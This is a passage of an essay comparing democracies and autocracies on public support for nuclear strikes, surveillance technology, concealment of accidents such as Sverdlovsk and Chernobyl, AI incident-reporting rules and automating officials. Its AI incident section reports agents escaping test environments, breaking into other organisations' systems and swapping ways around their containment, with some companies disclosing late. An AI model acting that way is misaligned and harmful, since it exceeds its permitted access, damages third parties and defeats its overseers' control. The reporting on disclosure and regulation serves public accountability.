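The political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked Americans to imagine a similar choice in a war with Iran. The United States could invade and lose about 20,000 soldiers, or force a surrender with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Their paper, *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), reports that most respondents put protecting American troops and winning the war ahead of sparing foreign civilians. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion.

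More respondents would approve of the strike than preferred it to a ground war. The Journalist's Resource, which summarises academic research for reporters, reports that 52.3% preferred the ground war when the strike would kill two million people. The other 47.7% preferred the strike, but 60% would approve of it. At least about 12% of respondents would therefore have chosen the ground war but accepted a president's decision to use the bomb. An elected leader may thus have more freedom to attack than the public's preferences suggest.

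Respondents seem to have objected more to the number of deaths than to the type of weapon. When the death toll was 100,000, they judged nuclear and conventional strikes about equally harshly. Support also varied with age and politics. Among Republicans, 69.5% favoured the strikes, compared with 48.4% of Democrats.

Later experiments show that these answers can easily move in either direction. In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) gave nearly 3,000 Americans variations of the Iran scenario and found that several mental shortcuts increased support for a strike. One is *psychic numbing*, in which people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of victims, so two million deaths may feel little worse than 100,000.

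Charli Carpenter and Alex Montgomery repeated Sagan and Valentino's survey and found that support for a nuclear strike dropped sharply after small changes in the question, especially when the changes prompted people to think about ethics or law. *US public opinion could tie Trump's hands in war with Iran* (Carpenter, 2025) also describes a July 2024 survey that included Americans with military training. About half said they would obey an order to launch a nuclear strike on an Iranian city, and more than a third said they would refuse. In a June 2025 follow-up, the share who would obey was five percentage points lower.

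Survey respondents can easily say they would disobey an order they will never receive. Still, the results suggest that a free press and independent lawyers could make a difference by raising objections before a decision, provided the public knows that a strike is being considered. None of the surveys compares Americans with people under autocracies, so they cannot show whether voters are a better or worse restraint than a party committee.

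### Who buys surveillance technology

Surveillance systems are far more common than nuclear weapons, and governments usually use them on their own populations. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance. It was most common in liberal democracies, 51% of which used it, compared with 37% of closed autocracies. Chinese companies supplied the technology to 63 countries and American companies to 32.

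These figures measure ownership rather than abuse. Rich countries can afford more technology, and many of them are democracies. Feldstein also counts a city that manages traffic with smart cameras much like one that uses cameras to find protesters.

More autocracies than democracies are known to have bought spyware, which secretly copies messages and other data from a person's phone. Feldstein and Brian Kot found in 2023 that at least 74 governments, 44 of them autocracies and 30 democracies, had bought commercial spyware or tools for extracting data from seized devices since 2011. There are roughly 90 countries of each kind, so about half of autocracies and a third of democracies were known buyers. Companies based in Israel or connected to it had supplied 56 of the 74, so a democracy was the main source of a tool that autocracies often use against journalists and exiles.

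Democracies have misused spyware too. In 2024 Poland's justice minister reported that the previous government's agencies had used Pegasus, an Israeli spyware program, against 578 people, including opposition politicians, between 2017 and 2022. Poles learned the number only after an election removed that government and made it possible to investigate the spying.

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and his co-authors found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after protests, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts then developed more new products and became more likely to export them. The study is good evidence that tools of repression can spread abroad, because it traces the steps from protests to exports.

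Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to import China's surveillance AI, above all in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports did not show the same bias. The imports also coincided with a decline in the buyers' political institutions. The technology may have contributed to the decline, but governments that were already becoming more repressive would also have had reason to buy it.

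### Surveillance and targeting systems in six states

In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They followed each system through ten stages, from the original idea to its current use, and looked for features that could help a government repress people or avoid accountability. They found these features in both democracies and autocracies, although they had expected them to differ significantly between regimes.

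In Xinjiang, a police platform combines medical, location, utility and communications data on Uyghurs and other residents. Advanced cameras feed the platform, but it appears to use simple rules to select people for detention. Moscow's metro introduced facial recognition as a convenient way to pay fares. By 2022, police had used it to find and detain 141 people for taking part in protests. Past protesters also reported that police arrested them ahead of major holidays, before any protest had begun.

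The American system, made by Flock Safety, reads number plates in more than 6,000 cities. Businesses and homeowners' associations own many of the cameras and may share data with police, sometimes in ways that let federal agencies get around state laws. Officers must record why they search the database, but many give reasons so vague that an audit is useless. British police have wide discretion in using vans with live facial recognition because the country has no specific law on the technology. Israel's system, Lavender, recommends people in Gaza as military targets and is the only one of the six designed for lethal use.

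Sania and colleagues did not compare the scale or impact of the six systems, so their findings do not mean that the systems are equally harmful. A vague search log in an American police department and the mass detention of Uyghurs could both count as failures of oversight. The researchers deliberately looked for features that enable abuse and left the safeguards that might offset them for later research. They also chose systems with enough public information to study.

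Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck to detect welfare fraud and found that it was more likely to wrongly flag people who were not Dutch citizens or had non-Western nationalities. The city abandoned it after a series of bias audits, making it the only one of the six systems that officials formally dismantled. One example cannot show how often democracies correct their mistakes, but it shows that the same technical flaw can have very different consequences depending on whether independent people can examine it and officials are willing to listen.

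### Setting the alarm threshold

Even a government with no legal limits on surveillance has to decide how suspicious someone must look before the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A system that flags people on weak evidence will flag many innocent people and may anger them, but one that requires strong evidence will miss real opponents.

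Suppose a regime is searching for 1,000 protest organisers in a population of 10 million. Its software gives everyone a risk score and flags anyone who scores above a threshold set by officials. With a low threshold, it flags 90% of the organisers and 1% of everyone else. With a high threshold, it flags 40% of the organisers and 0.01% of everyone else.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
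| Organisers flagged | 900 | 400 |
| Organisers missed | 100 | 600 |
| Other people flagged | about 100,000 | about 1,000 |
| Share of flagged people who are organisers | 0.9% | 29% |

At the low threshold, the 1% error rate applies to almost 10 million people, while the 90% success rate applies to only 1,000 organisers, so more than 99 of every 100 people flagged are innocent. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but leaves 600 organisers free.

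Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that better AI can move this trade-off but never remove it, because organisers are rare and change their behaviour to avoid detection. They are right, but the size of the improvement matters. If a better system flagged 90% of organisers and only 0.01% of other people, it would flag 900 organisers and about 1,000 others. Almost half of those listed would be organisers, and a police force could investigate everyone on the list.

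A second check can also help. If the regime ran a separate test, with the same 90% and 1% rates, on everyone flagged at the low threshold, 810 organisers and about 1,000 others would still be flagged. This works only if the second test makes different mistakes from the first. If both rely on the same misleading messages, the second will repeat many of the first one's errors.

The dilemma also depends on false alarms harming the regime, and in Xinjiang they seem to have done it little harm. Leaked documents show that in one week in June 2017 the police platform there flagged 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. Officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps and arrested another 706. A government can set a very low threshold for suspicion when the people it wrongly detains belong to a small minority with no court to help them and little support from the majority. Weak rights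 therefore make calibration easier for the regime, but they expose more innocent people to detention.

Mistakes that affect the majority are riskier for a regime. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Chinese health authorities gave people a green, yellow or red code that determined whether they could travel. In 2022 local officials in Henan province reportedly turned the codes of bank customers red to keep them from travelling to a protest over their frozen savings. That November, protests against pandemic controls broke out in several cities, and on 7 December the government relaxed the rules. Anastasopoulos and Lian see this as *threshold whiplash*, in which a regime tightens control until people resist and then abruptly loosens it. But the virus had also become much harder to contain and the lockdowns were damaging the economy, so the case is only weak evidence that errors in the software forced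 the change.

Iran used street cameras to find women who broke its head-covering rules, but many women kept defying the rules. The cameras could identify individuals but could not prevent a mass revolt, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests across all 31 provinces. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by shooting protesters, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

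These failures contrast with the finding by Beraja and colleagues that facial recognition reduced later protests in China. Both can be true if surveillance works well against small protests, where police can identify and deter the organisers, but poorly once anger is widespread. Anastasopoulos and Lian acknowledge that AI is effective when the police already have a suspect, as they did with the people arrested in Moscow before holidays.

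Surveillance can also mislead the ruler who relies on it. Local officials may suppress or invent alarms to please their superiors, much as Chinese officials reported false harvests to Mao. People pretend to be loyal when they know the state is watching, so the system records more loyalty than exists. A ruler who trusts those records could wrongly conclude that the public would support him in a war.

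## Accidents with dangerous technology and their concealment

A government can accidentally kill its own citizens with a dangerous technology. Accidents happen under every kind of government, but whether the same accident happens again depends largely on who learns about the first one.

### How secrecy makes accidents worse

If officials hide an accident, other sites with the same fault get no warning. Doctors and firefighters may not know what escaped or who was exposed to it, and outside experts cannot correct a design they have never seen. The officials responsible often keep their posts, because nobody can publicly blame them for an accident the state has not acknowledged.

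Suppose ten sites share a fault that gives each a 2% chance of an accident every year. If officials hide every accident and nobody fixes the fault, the expected number of accidents over 20 years is:

*10 × 0.02 × 20 = 4*

If officials instead report the first accident and engineers immediately repair all ten sites, there can be only one. The chance that it happens at some point in those 200 site-years is:

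*1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%*

Openness therefore reduces the expected number of accidents from four to about one. It prevents later accidents but not the first, which comes after about five years on average.

The calculation assumes that the risk at each site is constant and independent of the others, that nobody learns from a hidden accident, and that a reported one leads to a complete repair. If the repairs took two years, the expected number would be about 1.4. If they removed only half the risk, it would be about 2.5. Secrecy may also be less harmful than the example suggests, because an agency that hides an accident from the public but tells its own engineers can still repair every site.

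Reporting *near misses*, events that could have become accidents but did not, would help even more. If there are ten near misses for every accident, and the first event of either kind leads to repairs everywhere, the chance that an accident comes first is only one in eleven, so the expected number of accidents falls to about 0.09.

Punishment can discourage people from reporting their mistakes. A technician who expects to go to prison for a mistake will try to hide it. American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional errors to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators decided that the information was worth more than the punishment.

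### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

On 2 April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from Compound 19, a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and at least 66 people died. The Soviet Union had joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and then secretly expanded its programme to make them. Admitting the leak would have revealed that it was breaking the treaty.

Ken Alibek, later a deputy head of the programme's nominally civilian arm, describes the cause in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999). A technician removed a clogged filter from the exhaust of a machine that dried the spores, and left a note. His supervisor did not record the removal in the logbook, so the next shift ran the machine without a filter for several hours. Alibek heard this from colleagues, and he dates the leak a few days too early, so the details may not be exact.

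Officials blamed contaminated meat. Faina Abramova, a local pathologist, identified anthrax at an autopsy about eight days after the leak, when several people had died. If Alibek is right that staff noticed the missing filter the same night, commanders could have warned hospitals a week earlier. An earlier warning mattered because antibiotics work best before symptoms appear, and some victims did not fall ill until more than a month after the leak.

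The KGB confiscated hospital records, but Abramova and her colleague Lev Grinberg kept tissue samples and notes, and in 1993 they helped publish findings from 42 autopsies. The official story had persuaded some foreign experts. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, considered it plausible after questioning Soviet doctors in the 1980s. In 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, who had led the Communist Party in the Sverdlovsk region during the outbreak, said that the military had caused it. Meselson then took a team to the city. Their paper, *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), showed that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of Compound 19. Animals had died along the same line up to 50 kilometres away.

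The programme continued after the leak. Alibek writes that the army moved anthrax production to Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, where he developed a more powerful version. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after another senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. No public evidence shows whether the army told its other laboratories to check their filters, so the Sverdlovsk case is better evidence that secrecy delays treatment than that it causes repeated accidents.

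A government can investigate an accident openly and quickly and still not prevent another failure at the same site. In August 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright, probably through faulty drains, and infected cattle nearby. The British government published two investigations the following month. In November, another fault at the site let live virus into the drains again, although this time it did not get out.

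### Chernobyl

Soviet engineers knew about one of the faults behind the Chernobyl disaster three years before it happened. Chernobyl used RBMK reactors, whose control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. Lowering the rods from their highest position could briefly speed up the reaction in the bottom of the core before slowing it. Engineers noticed this in 1983 during tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. According to *INSAG-7* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, the designers told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods. They never imposed the restriction, and the matter seems to have been forgotten.

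On 26 April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, ran a safety test with nearly all the control rods withdrawn. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the power surged and the reactor exploded. The operators had broken several rules, but they did not know that the button could raise the power. A 1975 accident near Leningrad, at a reactor of the same RBMK design, had already shown how unstable the design could be, but few operators elsewhere had learned the details.

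Secrecy also made the consequences worse. The authorities waited about 36 hours before evacuating Pripyat, the town of nearly 50,000 people beside the plant. Soviet television first mentioned the accident on the evening of 28 April, after workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout. Many children in the region drank milk containing radioactive iodine, which collects in the thyroid gland. According to the United Nations' radiation committee, doctors had found more than 6,000 thyroid cancers by 2005 among people exposed as children or teenagers, and the milk had probably caused a large share of them.

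Poland was also a communist one-party state, but it protected its children much faster. Its monitoring stations detected the fallout on 28 April, and within days the government gave about ten million children ordinary iodine to keep their thyroids from absorbing radioactive iodine. Poland received much less fallout than the area around Chernobyl, so its task was easier. Its leaders also had no accident of their own to hide, which may have mattered more than regime type.

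In August 1986, a Soviet delegation gave foreign experts in Vienna a detailed account of the Chernobyl accident that mainly blamed the operators. The International Atomic Energy Agency's advisers largely accepted it, but after more information emerged, their later report *INSAG-7* gave much more weight to the reactor's design. By then a Soviet court had sentenced the plant's director and two senior engineers to ten years in labour camps. Publicly blaming a machine's operators but not its designers can therefore help to hide a design fault.

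Soviet engineers modified the control rods and fuel in the other RBMKs after the Chernobyl disaster. None has exploded since, and several still operate in Russia. One would expect this from the illustration, except that the repairs required an accident too large to hide.

### SARS in China

The respiratory disease SARS appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002 and came from animals rather than a laboratory. It is still useful evidence about concealment because China's response changed abruptly while its form of government stayed the same.

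Chinese regulations treated information about an infectious disease as a state secret until the health ministry announced it. According to Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese public health, a report on the new disease, later named SARS, reached Guangdong's health bureau in late January 2003 marked "top secret" and lay unopened for almost three days because no official with permission to read it was available. On 21 February, a doctor who had treated patients in Guangdong checked into a Hong Kong hotel, where he infected guests who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

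On 3 April, the health minister said Beijing had seen only 12 cases of SARS. Jiang Yanyong, a retired army surgeon, knew of 60 patients in a single military hospital and told journalists. Army hospitals did not report to the city's health authorities, so some civilian officials may not have known the true number. On 20 April, the leadership dismissed the minister and Beijing's mayor, and the city raised its count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. The government then imposed strict quarantines and built a hospital with 1,000 beds in about a week. By the time the epidemic ended that summer, it had infected about 8,100 people worldwide and killed 774.

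China later built an online system that let hospitals report infections directly to national authorities. When the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory in spring 2004, infecting nine people and killing one, the health ministry announced the cases and later punished the officials responsible. But a fast reporting system does little good if doctors are afraid to use it, and in January 2020 police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning colleagues about the disease that became known as COVID-19.

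### Accidents that democracies hid

Two serious nuclear accidents happened within two weeks of each other in 1957, one in an autocracy and one in a democracy. On 29 September, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at the Mayak plutonium plant in the Urals. The Soviet government eventually moved more than 10,000 people away but did not publicly admit the accident until 1989. The CIA learned of it within a few years and also kept quiet.

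On 10 October 1957, workers at Windscale, in north-west England, found that a reactor making plutonium for British nuclear weapons was on fire. The government did not hide the fire, and within days it banned the sale of milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. But the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, withheld the official inquiry's report and published a shorter account that stressed mistakes by the staff. He feared that publishing the full report would make the United States less willing to share nuclear secrets. The full report became public in 1988. A 2007 reassessment estimated that the fire may have caused about 240 cancers.

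Britain hid the findings of the inquiry into the Windscale fire for almost as long as the Soviet Union hid the Kyshtym explosion. The important difference was that British families quickly learned not to drink local milk. Engineers also permanently shut down both reactors, so the same fire could not happen again. The secrecy mostly protected politicians, since voters could not judge how badly the government had run the programme.

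From 1951, the US Atomic Energy Commission exploded nuclear bombs above ground in Nevada as tests and told people living downwind that they were in no danger. It gave film manufacturers forecasts of where fallout would land so that they could protect their products, but gave no such warning to dairy farmers or parents. When thousands of sheep died after tests in 1953, the commission denied that radiation was responsible.

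Researchers using data from the National Cancer Institute later estimated that iodine from the tests would cause about 11,000 to 212,000 extra thyroid cancers nationwide. Lawsuits and congressional investigations exposed much of the deception in the late 1970s and 1980s, and Congress approved compensation in 1990. The disclosures came too late to protect anyone from the fallout, because the United States had moved its tests underground long before.

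### Near-accidents with American nuclear weapons

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan used declassified records to examine the safety of the American nuclear force, and compared two theories. *High reliability theory* holds that organisations can run dangerous systems safely if they make safety a priority, train constantly and build in backups. *Normal accidents theory*, which the sociologist Charles Perrow developed, holds that parts of complicated systems eventually fail together in ways that nobody foresaw, and that backups add new ways to fail.

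Sagan found that the history of the US nuclear force fitted Perrow's theory better than high reliability theory, even though the force had money, discipline and strong reasons to be careful. On 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, which was the signal for fighters carrying nuclear weapons to take off. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

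Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. Someone had been running a test tape of an attack when a satellite appeared on the radar. The military had only just assigned the radar to watch Cuba, as extra protection against a surprise attack.

Sagan also found that the armed forces learned less from such events than they should have. To protect their careers and budgets, some officers left embarrassing details out of their reports, and commanders could present a narrow escape as proof that the safeguards worked. The Defense Department publicly listed 32 serious nuclear weapons accidents from 1950 to 1980. In *Command and Control* (2013), the journalist Eric Schlosser describes a study by Sandia, a nuclear weapons laboratory, which found that at least 1,200 weapons had been involved in "significant" incidents and accidents by 1968.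 Only the list of 32 was available to voters, although the two figures count different things and most of the incidents were minor.

The Soviet record is much thinner. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system registered sunlight on clouds as American missiles, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly reported it as a false alarm. The public did not hear about it until the 1990s. Petrov said that his superiors reprimanded him over his paperwork and that rewarding him would have meant blaming the system's designers. No researcher has had the same access to Soviet records as to American ones, so the number of known cases is not evidence that the American force was more dangerous.

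### What comparisons between countries show

No study has compared accident rates with dangerous technology across regimes using data undistorted by secrecy. The nearest evidence concerns other disasters, especially famine. The economist Amartya Sen argued that no substantial famine has occurred in an independent democracy with a relatively free press. Newspapers tell the government that people are starving, and elections give it a reason to act. He mainly compared China, where false harvest reports worsened the famine of the Great Leap Forward, with India, which has had no famine on that scale since independence.

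Sen claimed that democracy prevents famine, not hunger in general. He and Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate was so much higher than China's that India had as many extra deaths every eight years as the Chinese famine had caused in total. Reporters and opposition parties can easily attack a government over a famine, but undernourishment that changes little from year to year seldom makes news.

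In a 2002 study, Timothy Besley and Robin Burgess compared 16 Indian states from 1958 to 1992. When harvests fell or floods struck, state governments distributed more food and spent more on relief where newspaper circulation was higher. Every state held elections, so this comparison separates the effect of the press from that of democracy better than comparing India with China does. However, states with more newspaper readers may differ in other ways that make their governments more responsive.

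Critics have challenged Sen's claim in its absolute form. Olivier Rubin pointed to famine deaths in Bihar in 1966–67, Malawi in 2002 and Niger in 2005, all under elected governments. Thomas Plümper and Eric Neumayer argued in 2009 that even a democratic government may do little if a famine affects only a small part of the population. Defenders can reply that these famines were small or that the democracies were weak, but excluding every democracy that fails would make the claim impossible to refute. The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that a free press and elections make mass starvation much less likely.

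Matthew Kahn studied 73 countries from 1980 to 2002 and found that richer and more democratic ones also suffered fewer deaths from natural disasters. Underreporting by less democratic governments probably makes the measured difference smaller than the real one. China, for example, did not publish the death toll of the 1976 Tangshan earthquake, officially about 242,000, until three years later.

In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), the economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much individual leaders affect economic growth. Leaders often leave office because the economy is doing badly, which makes it hard to tell whether a new leader caused the change that follows. Jones and Olken therefore studied 57 leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents, since the timing of such deaths has little to do with the economy. Growth changed significantly after autocrats died,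 sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse, but not after democratic leaders died.

Economic growth in autocracies depends more on who is in charge, but this does not mean that autocracies perform worse on average. If the same is true of safety, one autocrat might insist on strict laboratory precautions and his successor might drop them, with nobody able to object. However, Jones and Olken did not study accidents, and growth is a distant proxy for laboratory safety.

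### Why recorded accident rates mislead

When a country starts to report honestly, it will seem to become more dangerous. Beijing's SARS count rose ninefold in a day because the city published better figures, not because the virus had spread. Soviet newspapers rarely reported a domestic airliner crash unless foreigners were on board, so a count based on press reports would have made Soviet aviation look remarkably safe.

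Safety targets can also encourage officials to conceal accidents. In 2004, China gave each province limits on accidental deaths, and officials whose provinces exceeded them risked losing promotions. Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang found that many provinces reported totals just below their limits and very few reported totals just above them. Accidental deaths would not naturally follow this pattern, so officials were probably adjusting the figures, as others had with harvests and economic growth.

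Researchers can reduce the bias by studying accidents that are hard to hide, such as those that spread fallout abroad or kill foreigners. But these tend to be the largest accidents, and there are too few of them to compare regimes reliably. Near misses are more common, but governments can hide them almost completely.

### Rules for reporting AI incidents

Companies that build advanced AI now face similar choices about what to disclose. In 2026, AI *agents*, programs that carry out tasks on their own, repeatedly escaped from test environments and broke into other organisations' computers. Dozens of such incidents had occurred by November, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

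The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents are those that directly or indirectly lead to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment (quoted in DLA Piper, 2025).

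Companies that sign the European Commission's voluntary code, the *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise a first report within two days of learning that their model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. They must later explain the root cause. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which gives companies less reason to stay silent.

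No American federal law clearly requires companies to report these escapes (Fischer and Presta, *AI Goes Off Script*, 2026). California does require reports of "critical safety incidents", and New York and Illinois will from the start of 2027. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes the California law as a way to collect evidence about AI risks before lawmakers decide on stricter rules.

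As of July 2025, only China and the EU required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). China has since introduced general rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025 and set much shorter reporting deadlines than Western rules do.

| Jurisdiction | What companies must report | Deadline |
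|---|---|---|
| EU | Serious incidents involving the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| US federal government | No clear duty | None |
| California | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York and Illinois, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours |
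| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, whether or not they involve AI | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure |

A short reporting deadline helps the government learn of an accident quickly, but it doesn't ensure that anyone else finds out. The SARS report reached Guangdong's health bureau in January 2003 but didn't help doctors in Hong Kong. European reports are also confidential, so another developer whose system has the same fault may learn of it only if the AI Office or the reporting company passes on a warning.

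### What AI companies have disclosed

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office, published a technical report and let an outside group investigate. Anthropic also published a report after its Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. These disclosures gave other developers far more information than the Soviet nuclear industry gave its operators after the accident near Leningrad.

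Other disclosures came late. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached the government's Medicare statistics portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. The company later apologised. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and Google told the public almost two months later, when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about it.

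Thousands of OpenAI's agents also took over a German website for programmers in May, before the Hugging Face breach, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026) reported that the agents left about 18,000 messages, swapping answers to test questions and sharing ways around the restrictions meant to contain them. The public learned of the takeover in September, when researchers published their findings, but OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known for weeks. An early warning might have helped prevent later escapes, but it is unclear whether anyone at the company noticed the messages in time to give one.

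OpenAI did file a report about the website with the Commission, which has not said when it received the report. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) argues that the law may not have required one, since nobody died and no critical infrastructure failed. It is also unclear whether the law required a report on the Hugging Face breach, because the Commission's guidance treats cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. In the United States, Fischer and Presta found that no escape had clearly met the states' definition of a critical safety incident. Much of what the public knows about these escapes therefore comes from voluntary disclosures, researchers and journalists.

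European regulators have so far done more than American ones. The AI Office judged OpenAI's report on Hugging Face insufficient, and in October the Commission asked both OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, and fines could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for research protects companies whose models escape during tests.

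Most known escapes come from American companies, but those companies work in a country where reporters can question them and outside researchers can publish. A lack of similar reports from Chinese companies would not show that their agents behave better. Even the American record is incomplete. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour. Most were presumably harmless, but some may have been near misses. The European code asks companies to track near misses but does not require them to report each one separately, so a company can fix a fault in its own models without telling competitors whose models have the same fault.

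## Replacing officials and soldiers with AI

Every ruler needs other people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse, stall, leak information or desert. This gives them some control over what a state does, even where no law lets them object. AI could weaken that control by making officials easier to watch or by doing their work. Governments have begun to use AI for both purposes, but most of the larger consequences that researchers describe are still predictions.

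### How refusal restrains a ruler

On 3 December 2024, South Korea's elected president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the army's special forces later testified that Yoon had told him to drag legislators out of the building, and that he had not obeyed. The legislators voted against martial law within three hours. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it attributed that vote partly to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

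Soldiers refuse orders in dictatorships too. In February 2011, two Libyan colonels flew their fighter jets to Malta and said their commanders had told them to bomb protesters in Benghazi. But a refusal achieves little if the ruler can easily replace whoever refuses. In May 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead the Chinese army's 38th Group Army against protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him and found other commanders, and the troops killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

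Rulers need even more cooperation to fight a war. In September 2022, Putin ordered the mobilisation of 300,000 men to fight in Ukraine, and hundreds of thousands of Russians left the country within weeks. Over the next three years, his government avoided a second mobilisation and relied mainly on volunteers, whom it paid large bonuses. Russians' reluctance to fight made the war more expensive but did not end it.

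Officials can also obstruct a policy without openly refusing. They can lose paperwork, work slowly or talk to reporters, as the surgeon who exposed Beijing's false SARS figures did. But more obedient forces would sometimes make a country less dangerous. The Kwantung Army, for example, disobeyed its prime minister by starting a war.

### Software that watches officials

The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue that autocrats can use AI in two ways to avoid the trade-off between loyal and competent subordinates. They can monitor able officials closely enough to employ them safely, or replace them with machines. Gunitsky and Schneier first made the argument in *Foreign Affairs*, and Gunitsky summarises it in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026).

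China has used an AI system called Zero Trust to monitor officials. It compared records from more than 150 government databases to find signs of embezzlement and nepotism. Chen reports in *Is China’s corruption-busting AI system ‘Zero Trust’ being turned off* that it helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities used it. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019, which Gunitsky attributes to pressure from the bureaucrats it was monitoring.

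The retreat suggests that officials can sometimes defeat surveillance by acting together, even if each of them fears it. However, Zero Trust was a limited trial, and officials would find it harder to resist a system the national leader had personally demanded. In January 2025, Xi called for better anti-corruption tools, and new guidelines on using AI to check public bidding followed. The same month, investigators in Zhejiang province detained a manager of state assets after software detected suspicious patterns in several tenders. They found that he had taken bribes from bidders to pay off the people reviewing the bids, according to The Standard's *China enlists AI to sniff out corruption in public bidding*.

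These cases show that software can find corrupt officials, but finding disloyal ones is harder. A rigged tender leaves traces in prices, bank accounts and company records, whereas a general who would join a coup if he thought it would succeed may leave none, and may not know he would join until one begins. Plotters are also even rarer than protest organisers, so a system that searched for them would produce a larger share of false alarms.

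Repression can also spoil the data that such a system learns from. People who fear punishment hide what they think, so their messages give software less information for recognising dissent. The political scientist Eddie Yang calls this the "digital dictator's dilemma" and tested it with an experiment and data on censorship in China. The more censorship and repression there had already been, the less accurately AI identified what to censor. Its accuracy fell further during crises, when people revealed their real opinions, and adding more data did not easily fix the problem, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023). Yang studied the censorship of ordinary citizens, but officials have at least as much reason to hide their opinions.

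Monitoring officers could make a ruler better or worse informed, depending on what the software checks. Comparing a general's report on his division with its fuel use and orders for spare parts would make it harder for him to lie about whether the division could fight. But if the software searched his messages for criticism of the leader, it would be more dangerous for him to be honest. A ruler worried about coups will probably want the message searches more.

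Elected leaders can monitor their officials too. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa, 2026) argues that civil servants help protect democracy because politicians cannot fully observe what they believe or do. AI can combine records that were once kept in separate systems, which lets leaders identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. Nagawa therefore wants new laws to protect civil servants' independence.

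There are signs of this in the United States, though the evidence is thin. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported in April 2025 that Trump appointees had told managers at the Environmental Protection Agency that Elon Musk's team was using AI to look for staff messages hostile to Trump or Musk. The agency said it was not using AI to make personnel decisions, but did not directly say whether it was using AI to watch its staff.

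### Doing without officials

A ruler who replaces an official with a machine no longer has to worry about that official's loyalty. Margarita Simonyan, the head of the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated, and that their advantages include needing no salary and not getting arrested. They also cannot protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova did in March 2022 when she walked onto a live Russian news programme with an anti-war sign.

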